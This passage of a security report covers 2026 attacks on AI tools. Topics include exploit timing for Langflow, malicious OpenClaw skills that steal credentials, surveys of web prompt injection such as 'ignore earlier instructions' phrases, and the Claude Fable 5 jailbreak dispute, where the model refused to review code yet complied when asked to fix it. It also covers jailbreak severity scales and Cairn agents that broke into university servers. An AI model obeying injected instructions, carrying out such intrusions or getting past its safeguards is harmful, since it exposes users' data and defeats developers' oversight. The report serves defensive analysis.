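| First recorded probe of PraisonAI | GitHub's reviewed advisory, 11 May | 3 hours 44 minutes |

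The scanner's owner may have been watching GitHub's database, and if so, the shortest figure accurately measures that person's reaction time. But it understates how long operators had to prepare, because anyone following CVE records had three more days.

Decoys are good at recording when an attack arrives and what the intruder does next. Because they have no real users, almost any visitor who tries an exploit on one is malicious. But they cannot show how many real servers attackers broke into, and attackers who choose specific victims will never visit them. They also miss anything that happened before they were switched on. Sysdig built its Langflow decoys after the advisory, so they could not have recorded an attack in the first hours after it or in the five weeks after Levin's post. The first attack therefore came no later than twenty hours after the advisory.

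### OpenClaw's advisories

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and control through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can browse the web, manage files and run code. *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks* (Ristig and Hill, 2026) reports that the assistant became the most bookmarked project on GitHub within weeks of its launch. It attracted security researchers just as quickly.

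*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Researchers added 150 in the last 12 days of February, while the developers were still merging patches for the first wave. The total reached 602 by 15 May, or nearly six a day, according to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026). At that rate, someone who updated OpenClaw once a week would have received about 40 fixes at a time.

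Popular software gets more scrutiny, and a project that publishes its vulnerabilities looks worse than one that hides them, so a large number of advisories does not prove that OpenClaw was unusually badly written. Different advisories can also describe the same vulnerability. CIRCL's *GHSA-V5FF-9Q35-Q26F* (2026), a June advisory for Langflow, appears to describe the March problem again.

The volume of OpenClaw disclosures made patching harder. Ristig and Hill found that vulnerabilities were being disclosed faster than CVE numbers were assigned. Most tools that tell an organisation what to patch rely on those numbers, so a company's security dashboard could fail to list a vulnerable copy of OpenClaw. One of the serious vulnerabilities, called ClawJacked, let a malicious website use repeated guessing to break into an agent running on a visitor's computer. OpenClaw's developers released a fix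 on 26 February.

### Malicious plugins

OpenClaw's plugins, called skills, are sets of written instructions, often with some code. Users can install a skill by asking the agent for it. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish one on ClawHub, the official marketplace.

Criminals attacked OpenClaw users through malicious skills on ClawHub, without needing a vulnerability in OpenClaw itself. The security firm Koi Security began checking ClawHub in late January and on 1 February disclosed the campaign, which became known as ClawHavoc. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the attackers gave their skills names resembling those of popular ones and inflated the download counts and ratings. Once installed, the skills stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and API keys for AI models.

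*ASTELD* (2026) traces the growing count of malicious skills. Koi Security identified 341 among 2,857, or 12%. Another company, Bitdefender, found at least 824 among more than 10,700, and later reports put the total at 1,184. The increase doesn't measure how fast the campaign spread, because each count covered more skills than the last.

A small number of accounts uploaded the malicious skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* attributes the 1,184 skills to twelve accounts and 677 of them to a single one, although *ASTELD* attributes only 354 to the actor it names. A banned attacker could start uploading again after waiting a week for a new account.

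Later surveys covered more marketplaces. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed malicious skills by observing their behaviour. *MalSkills* (2026) used a program to flag suspicious skills in seven marketplaces, and two of the researchers then checked each flagged skill. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned three marketplaces and separately counted skills that hid a harmful purpose behind a useful one.

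| Survey | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* | 134,934 | 82 (hidden purpose only) | 0.06% |

These shares are far below Koi Security's 12%. Koi examined one marketplace at the height of a campaign, whereas the later surveys included other marketplaces and required stricter proof. The later figures are also minimums, because researchers could confirm only the skills that a detector had flagged. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, but its researchers did not have time to review every flagged skill. Even a small share matters in a marketplace as large as ClawHub, which offered more than 56,000 skills by July, according to *Beware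 of Agentic Botnets* (2026).

Scanning uploads has helped less than the marketplaces hoped. *MalSkills* found 262 of its 400 malicious skills in three marketplaces that already had security checks. *ASTELD* argues that conventional scanners are unsuited to checking skills because a skill can do harm through plain English instructions, without any malicious code. Most attackers seem not to have needed this weakness, however. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that most were familiar software supply-chain attacks in a new setting.

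After receiving reports, marketplaces removed all 157 of the skills in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. Removal protects people who have not yet installed a skill, but those who have must find and delete it themselves, and even that may not be enough. *MalSkillBench* describes a skill that altered the agent so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never opened the skill again.

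### Prompt injection in actual use

Researchers have shown many times that hidden instructions can take over an agent, but two surveys of the public web suggest that criminals seldom used them in early 2026.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. They discarded matches in text that only discussed prompt injection, such as tutorials and news articles. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387.

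Most were attempts to confuse AI systems or keep them away. The researchers sorted the injections by purpose, and some had more than one.

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---:|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Exposing visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source, website or job candidate | 1,521 |
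| Stealing data | 13 |

About four fifths of the injections in the web archive came from the operators of the sites, and only 1.8% came from users' comments. Copying was common here as well. The researchers grouped the texts into 363 templates, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of the injections. One instruction to return random numbers appeared 3,504 times.

Few of these texts would have had much effect. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. The models followed the injected instructions in at most 8% of cases, a rate seen in smaller models reading plain text. When the models also received the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. But summarising is a fairly safe task, and one successful injection against an agent with access to customer records could cause serious harm.

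Google's threat researchers reached a similar conclusion from several monthly archives of 2 to 3 billion pages each. They searched for known phrases, used the Gemini model to sort the results and checked the remainder by hand. They found mainly pranks, self-promotion and instructions meant to guide or deter AI systems. A few prompt injections tried to steal data or delete files, but the researchers did not find the advanced methods published by security researchers in 2025 in use at significant scale. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the increase could be a small number of pages.

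Both surveys probably missed the most effective attacks because they relied on searches for stock phrases. The security company Forcepoint also searched public websites for such phrases and found real examples, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. But OpenAI has observed that the most effective injections read like ordinary attempts to manipulate a person, so they need not contain a stock phrase. An attacker targeting a particular victim also has little reason to leave the text on a public page where an archive will collect it.

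Email is the more worrying route because an attacker can send a message straight to a chosen victim's agent. It is also much harder to survey, since mailboxes are private, and the web figures cannot be used to estimate how common email attacks are. AgentForger's inbox commands and the 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot demonstrate that emailed instructions can control an agent, but they do not show how often criminals try it.

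Demonstrations have outpaced known attacks. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes four demonstrations from about ten days in July. In one, any other extension in a user's browser could fake a click and make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's email. *MalSkills* found data theft in about 90% of its malicious skills from marketplaces. A thief whose code is already running on the victim's computer does not need to manipulate a model, which may be why criminals have been slower to adopt the demonstrated methods.

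### Testing the time-to-exploit figures

Sysdig presents its Langflow result as part of a general trend, citing the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks more than 83,000 CVEs. According to the project, the median time to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024, and by 2023 attackers had exploits for 44% of exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. The security company Rapid7, quoted by The Hacker News, found that the median time between a vulnerability's publication and its addition to CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to five over the past year. Clark's more recent cases include two other AI tools, Marimo and LMDeploy, that attackers also exploited within hours.

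These figures cover only vulnerabilities that someone exploited. If developers disclose 1,000 vulnerabilities and attackers exploit 20 of them, 11 on the first day, the median time to exploit is less than a day even though 98% were never attacked. The median is useful to an operator who already knows that a vulnerability will attract attackers, but it is little help in judging an average entry among OpenClaw's 602 advisories.

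Recent vulnerabilities have also had less time to be attacked late. One published in 2018 can enter the data with a delay of six years, but one published in mid-2024 had been public for only about 626 days when Sysdig quoted the median in March 2026, so its delay could not have been 771 days.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose attackers have not sped up at all, and the chance of a first attack is the same every day, with a true median of 771 days. The share of eventually exploited vulnerabilities that attackers have used by day t is then

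F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/771)

By day 626 the share is 43%. For an analyst who can see only those cases, the median is the day when F reaches half of 43%, or about day 270. The median would appear to fall from 771 days to 270 even if attackers' behaviour had not changed.

Missing late attacks could make the time from disclosure to attack appear to fall, but not to a few hours, so they cannot explain the whole trend. Earlier warnings or better records of early attacks might explain some of the rest. The Langflow timestamps still show that an attacker had a working exploit within a day of disclosure, and others used it to take data.

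Rapid7's measure has a different problem, because it ends when CISA adds the vulnerability to its catalogue. CISA added Langflow's five days after the CVE record was published, which matches the new median, but a week after the first recorded attack. The measure also falls if CISA's staff add entries faster, even if attacks start no sooner.

Several of these sources also sell security products. Sysdig's Langflow report ends by recommending the kind of attack detection that Sysdig supplies, and Rapid7 sells tools for managing vulnerabilities. This affects which cases they publicise, because a report that nobody attacked a newly disclosed vulnerability for three months would do little to promote their products, but it is no reason to doubt their server logs.

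### How long operators stay exposed

Sysdig puts the median time organisations take to install a patch at about 20 days across many kinds of software. It suspects that Langflow's operators may be slower, since many belong to data science teams that do not follow the patching schedules for a company's main systems.

If operators patch at a constant rate and half have finished after 20 days, the share still exposed t days after a fix appears is

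U(t) = 2^(−t/20)

Twenty hours is 0.83 days, which gives U = 0.97. When the first attack on Langflow arrived, about 97% of operators would still have been exposed even if a good patch had come out with the advisory. The average time exposed is the area under the curve:

∫₀^∞ 2^(−t/20) dt = 20 / ln 2 ≈ 29 days

The mean is longer than the median because a minority of operators take months to patch. The next table shows what would change if operators patched twice as fast.

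| Time since the fix | Still exposed if half patch within 20 days | Still exposed if half patch within 10 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 hours | 97% | 94% |
| 7 days | 78% | 62% |
| 20 days | 50% | 25% |
| 60 days | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| Mean exposure | 29 days | 14 days |

Doubling the speed hardly helps against an attacker who arrives on the first day, but it halves the average exposure, which helps against later attacks like the campaign that installed cryptocurrency miners on Langflow servers weeks later. A late patch adds to everyone's exposure. Langflow's operators waited at least nine days for a working official release, which would raise the mean in this example to at least 38 days.

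Patching is less regular in practice than in the formula. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) followed internet-reachable servers running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own machine. It used the version number each server reported to judge whether the operator had installed the fixes for five vulnerabilities. The study attributes the drop in the share of vulnerable servers mainly to changes in the population of servers. The share can fall because old servers disappear and new ones start with newer software, even if many of the remaining operators do nothing. An old version number does not prove that a server is exploitable, since its settings may block the attack.

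Operators can act before a patch exists. Sysdig advised Langflow's users to restrict access to the vulnerable function or take the server off the public internet. It also told them to replace any passwords and API keys stored on an exposed server. Installing version 1.9.0 would keep new intruders out, but a key copied in March would still work until its owner cancelled it.

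## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the rating of jailbreaks, June–November 2026

The developer of a hosted model can remove it in an evening, while operators of self-hosted software can take weeks to close a weakness. Anthropic removed Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it, when the US government restricted access to the model over a reported way around its safeguards. People still disagree about how serious the weakness was. Anthropic and then the Frontier Model Forum responded with draft scales for rating jailbreaks.

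### The launch and a public claim

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It also gave a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, called Mythos 5, which they use to find and repair software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting these vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Because Fable 5 is the same model, only its safeguards kept the public from using those abilities.

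The main safeguards were classifiers that blocked risky requests and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it called a safety margin. SecurityWeek reported at the launch that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic acknowledged that Britain's AI Security Institute had made early progress towards one, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*.

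Within 48 hours, Pliny the Liberator announced on X that Fable 5 was "liberated". Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what appeared to be the model's system prompt. Infobae reports that Pliny had combined several known ways of disguising forbidden requests.

Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, its spokesperson argued that Pliny had got past the model's own refusals, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models, but had not disabled the separate classifiers. The spokesperson also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic does not regard disclosure of the system prompt as a cybersecurity risk and publishes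 its system prompts itself.

Schneier (2026) disagreed in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, writing that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. The disagreement is partly about what "jailbreak" means. Pliny's screenshots, if genuine, show a jailbreak in the usual sense, because the model produced something its developer had trained it to refuse. Anthropic counted only answers that got past its core safeguards and gave real help with a dangerous task. Outsiders cannot check which model wrote each answer, because Anthropic holds the records. FAR.AI tried and failed to find a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 that summer, which fits Anthropic's account. This does not refute Pliny's account, because FAR.AI used only attacks that did not adapt to the model.

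### Amazon's report reaches the White House

Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, were testing Fable 5 in the same week. They documented a different way around its cybersecurity safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June, on a call with White House officials that had been arranged to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

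According to Fortune (2026), it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other unnamed companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take down both models and no details of the threat. Herrera and Nolan's source close to the company said there was no sign of concern before this warning.

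The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The restriction applied even to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

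The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Anthropic and the administration had already fought over military use of Anthropic's models. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had been alarmed to find that Anthropic's expanded list of organisations with access to Mythos included a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. The same jailbreak of another company's model might therefore have had a much smaller effect.

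### The dispute over severity

Anthropic privately sent Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave the models open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the patches. Moussouris argues that this was ordinary defensive work and that nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

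A script that tests a patch may have to trigger the vulnerability, so it can closely resemble an exploit. Anthropic acknowledges that in one case Fable 5 produced code that demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability. But every other model Anthropic gave the task to produced the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that Amazon saw the same behaviour in every leading model it tested, including its own.

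Administration officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. Anthropic said the order contained no specific details of the concern and that the government had given the company only verbal evidence. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

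Anthropic and the government seem to have been judging different things. Anthropic compared what Amazon had obtained with what weaker models could produce, and found no difference. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, which suggests that the government was worried about what Fable 5 might do if its safeguards failed. Amazon's tests could not show whether Fable 5 posed that danger, because they used known and planted vulnerabilities. Such tests can show whether a safeguard lets a request through, but not whether the same request would uncover serious vulnerabilities that nobody else could find. The harm that Amazon demonstrated appears to have been small, and the published evidence does not test whether Fable 5 could do greater harm.

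### The return on 1 July

Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In July Moussouris complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from finding bugs.

A blocked request still goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The repair therefore does little to stop someone from finding those bugs. The repair would matter more if the technique could also have drawn out abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

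The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose failure had prompted the department's order, and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong.

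As conditions of the model's return, Anthropic agreed to search its own systems for weaknesses, plan later releases with the government and tell it about malicious use, according to the law firm Steptoe. The company also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, so they should no longer have to rely on a chance remark by an investor to learn of them. Sobhan (2026) notes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

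### A public post and a private report

Pliny's claim was public on X, but it had no visible effect on access to Fable 5. The private report of Amazon's technique led to the model's removal worldwide, although at first only Amazon, Anthropic and some officials knew of the technique. Access depended less on how many people knew of each weakness than on whether one of them could order a withdrawal.

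The withdrawal also made the private technique public. Anthropic outlined it in its statement on 12 June, and Fortune (2026) printed the exact three-word wording on 15 June. K(t), the number of actors able to use the technique, could have risen from a few dozen to anyone who read the news. But U(t), the share of systems still vulnerable, was zero for Fable 5 because nobody could access the model. By the time it returned, the new classifier could detect the technique. The shutdown therefore had the effect of an embargo, preventing use of the technique on Fable 5 until a defence was in place, though nobody had planned it that way.

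An ordinary embargo leaves the product running while the developer prepares a repair, but the withdrawal that took its place cut off every customer for more than two weeks. The Glasswing organisations that were using Mythos 5 to repair their software also lost access. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. That prediction depends on governments applying the rule to every developer, but it is hard to name a leading model that would meet it.

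### Anthropic's reporting programme and severity scale

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on the bug bounty platform HackerOne for reports of cyber jailbreaks in the model. It pays nothing, but anyone may take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Finders may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast this with the company's confidential programme for biological and chemical jailbreaks. They attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the risk does not seem lower in biology.

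Anthropic also proposed a way to rate such reports, so that developers and governments could agree on which ones were urgent. It published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in July, after consulting partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (none, or informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

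Four scores determine the level. Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with tools already available. Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks the jailbreak works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack once an attacker has it. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the jailbreak.

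Anthropic adds the scores together unless capability gain is zero, in which case scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Assessors can raise the resulting level but not lower it. They might raise it if a repair will take a long time, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability discovered in 2021 in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have given attackers something new, and its score would have reflected that. A jailbreak that produced the same output today would have zero capability gain, because the vulnerability is famous and every scanner detects it.

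The library assistant's quiz trick would likewise give readers information they could not get elsewhere if it revealed the ending of a detective novel a week before publication, but not a year later, when anyone could look the ending up.

The score can therefore rise as more people learn the jailbreak, which increases discoverability, or fall as more people learn what the jailbroken model would have told them, which reduces capability gain. A low score does not mean that the underlying software vulnerability is safe. Publishing a vulnerability makes a jailbreak that reveals it less valuable, but attacks on the vulnerability often multiply after publication.

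### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released Version 1.0 of its own framework for rating cyber jailbreaks. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks and accept comments until 21 December. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum advises against relying on the ratings before then. Tom's Hardware also found the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had shaped it.

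| What the score measures | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over existing tools | Highest if the output is at expert level, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences | Highest if the model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Range of uses | Zero if it works on only one vulnerability | Highest if it works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
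| Ease of use | Higher when the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with AI | Highest if a novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Zero if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret; highest if it is public or nearly so | Zero if it needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure; highest if anyone can look it up |

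The Forum scores each item from zero to three. It groups the first two as severity and the last two as likelihood, then combines the two groups into a rating from low to critical. As in Anthropic's draft, capability gain matters most, and the baseline changes as other tools improve.

The last two rows are the most directly relevant to how jailbreaks spread. A jailbreak that is easy to use can pass from an expert to thousands of people who do not understand it, as attack scripts did in the 1990s. One that needs constant expert guidance may stay with a few specialists even after publication. The two scores are separate because a jailbreak can be hard to find but easy to use, as when a long automated search produces text that anyone can paste.

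Anthropic's draft and the Forum's criterion treat secret jailbreaks differently. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak can score zero for discoverability because a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. This makes sense for the risk of copying but underrates the risk of rediscovery, because someone else can find the same jailbreak while the reporter stays silent. Few people knew of Amazon's technique on 11 June, which points towards a score of zero. But the technique was a request that programmers make every day, and the draft also gives the full score to anything so easy to find that it might as well be public. The Forum's criterion, as Tom's Hardware describes it, avoids this conflict because it is based on what an attacker would need in order to find the jailbreak.

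Both scales could also underrate a weakness that several models share. Suppose the same jailbreak works on two equally capable models. Each developer could count the other's model as an existing tool and score the capability gain from its own as zero. Repairing only one model would achieve little, since attackers would switch to the other, but the scores would not reflect the benefit of repairing both.

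### Developers as their own graders

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by criteria they do not publish. Developers like to advertise how well their models resist attack, so they have a reason to understate the severity of a successful jailbreak. The two welcome Anthropic's scale, which at least has public criteria, but a developer applying it would still choose the scores for its own models.

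The choice matters most for capability gain, where a zero overrides everything else. The Amazon finding would be rated CJS-0 on Anthropic's account, however easy it was to discover and use, but higher on the government's. The scale would have focused the argument in June on whether weaker models could do the same, which people can test, though it would not have settled the dispute. Anthropic's claim that they could is fairly well supported, because Anthropic named the models it had tried and Amazon reportedly found the same behaviour in others.

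Pliny's claim is harder for outsiders to grade. Anthropic based its verdict on its own records of which model answered and its own review of recent use. The verdict may well be correct, but only Anthropic can check it, and Anthropic's reputation was at stake.

Outsiders can have conflicts of interest too. Amazon had invested in Anthropic and also developed competing models, and the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting finders appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would have to include the decision in published statistics. The clearing house they want would eventually take over the grading.

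## AI agents that find and exploit flaws, and what they do to embargoes

Both draft scales score a jailbreak partly by how easily an attacker could find it. Ease of discovery also matters for vulnerabilities in the ordinary code that AI products contain, and AI agents are making these flaws easier to find. An attacker with a capable agent doesn't have to wait for a forum post or an advisory, because the agent may find a vulnerability unaided or infer it from a published fix.

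Suppose the maker of the library's image plugin publishes a change that adds the missing check on folders. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can then see the flaw. Skilled people have compared code this way for decades, but it takes time, and few would have bothered with a plugin for library catalogues. An agent can read the changes to thousands of such programs as they appear.

In 2024, Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 15 known vulnerabilities. It exploited 13 of them (87%) when given the public descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. An attacker using GPT-4 therefore depended on somebody else to publish a description first. By September 2026, an attacker's agents had found and used a vulnerability that nobody had described.

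### The attack on MONAI Label

On 8 September 2026, someone gave a team of AI agents a list of servers at East Asian universities and a single goal: to "obtain shell access", the ability to run commands on a machine. The agents ran on Cairn, a free framework suited to penetration testing, in which companies commission attacks on their own systems. Two days later, Amazon's security staff found the attacker's Cairn server open to the internet with no login, which let them read its full history of prompts and output. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, reports that the prompts were in Simplified Chinese and that Amazon has moderate confidence in a link to China.

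The agents' first two attempts failed. In one, they spent about 16 hours on a database at one university. In the other, they gathered about 80 real usernames from staff directories, laboratory websites and research papers, then spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of names and passwords. Their third attempt targeted a server running MONAI Label, free software that uses AI to help people annotate medical scans. The software had an unreported vulnerability, and about 11 minutes after the agents began to map the application, they could write files to the server. They took full control of the server in a later session.

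According to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026), the human operator stepped in once, directing the agents to other machines at a second university that ran the same software. Amazon's analysts believe the attacker had entered that network through the same vulnerability.

Amazon published its account on 20 November, 71 days after it found the server. On 23 November CISA added the vulnerability to its catalogue and gave US federal agencies three days to patch it, compared with two weeks for Langflow in March.

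The 11 minutes are a poor guide to what such agents usually achieve, because they cover only one success, which followed nearly a day of failure. Help Net Security reports that NorForge, a security firm, traced more than 1,100 attack projects to one group of Cairn users. Roughly one task in ten reached its goal, and the successful ones took just under 23 hours on average. Help Net Security also reports that Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted 10 breaches in 25 Cairn operations by another actor. Those agents mostly got in through weak passwords, faulty login checks and old vulnerabilities, so finding a new one seems to have been unusual.

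A success rate of one in ten is less reassuring when attackers lose so little by failing. Agents also save attackers work even when they fail to break in. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* describes an attacker who used the Chinese model DeepSeek to choose targets. According to Unit 42, this took minutes instead of hundreds of hours. The model's attempts to exploit those targets failed, while the attacker was working by hand elsewhere.

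Much of this evidence comes from attackers who left their own servers open, so we can infer little from it about careful ones. It is still relevant to an older pattern, in which attackers with a secret exploit used it on very few targets. In May 2026 Google reported a criminal zero-day exploit that it thought had probably been built with AI. The group behind the exploit had planned a fast mass attack. John Hultquist of Google's threat intelligence group said in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) that extortionists find it hard to keep using a zero-day for long, so their best option is to use it quickly. If new exploits became easier to find, that incentive would grow.

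### Ten minutes from a fix to the first probes

Attackers can also learn about a vulnerability from the people repairing it. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, helps maintain the programming language OCaml. In August 2026, developers shared a fix for cohttp, an OCaml library for web software, for discussion. Madhavapeddy wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that within about ten minutes a website was receiving probes for the kind of weakness the fix addressed. He concluded that automated programs were watching public code repositories. He had previously thought it reasonable to release a fix within a week or two.

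One website's experience is weak evidence. Scanners constantly try common tricks on websites, so some of these probes might have arrived anyway. A probe also doesn't show that its sender used AI, and as with PraisonAI, it may not lead to an attack.

The security company Calif provided better evidence that AI can work backwards from a fix, because it had done so itself. In June it published a vulnerability called HTTP/2 Bomb, which affected several web servers. In an explanation that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to the oss-sec mailing list, Calif said that any capable AI model could turn the public fixes into a working exploit, and that it had found Microsoft's web server and two other programs to be vulnerable this way. It published early so that users could protect themselves. A fix for one product can therefore expose others that share its weakness, much as a jailbreak can transfer between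 models.

Linux developers ran into a related problem in 2026. Hyunwoo Kim found a serious vulnerability in Linux's networking code and followed the usual procedure of explaining the danger to a closed list of security engineers while publishing the fix without comment. Someone else noticed the change, recognised what it meant and said so publicly, which ended the embargo.

InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Madhavapeddy's argument that open-source projects should patch and release faster, because agents can turn public clues into exploits before an embargo ends. The argument is strongest for the days between a visible fix and an official release, when more people can work out the attack but most users remain exposed because they have no release to install.

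Faster releases solve only part of the problem. If operators patch at the median speed that Sysdig reports, the average operator stays exposed for about 29 days after a release. Cutting the wait between a visible fix and its release from ten days to one would reduce total exposure only from 39 days to 30. Rushing a release also leaves less time for testing, and operators learn to delay updates after a patch breaks something. A project that can prepare a fix in private could avoid the wait between fix and release by publishing both together.

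### The PHP leak of October 2026

Two critical vulnerabilities in PHP, together called PHP2Shell, tested how an embargo holds up when the finders use AI. PHP is a programming language, not an AI product, and runs on about 70% of websites. Researchers at Calif found the vulnerabilities and built exploits in early August, partly with models supplied under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* quotes the consultant Daniel Card, who says that a human decided where to look and built on a similar bug from 2004.

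PHP's developers planned to release the fix together with other suppliers. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* records how that plan came apart.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers start to circulate, without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP's developers bring the release forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake and deletes it, but copies circulate |
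| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first request from a tool named after the vulnerabilities |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, publishes copies containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled release of the fix |

One of the first leaks was an honest mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that a self-employed consultant posted the CVE numbers to warn other PHP users, after a contact said there was no embargo. She had heard the same from her own contact.

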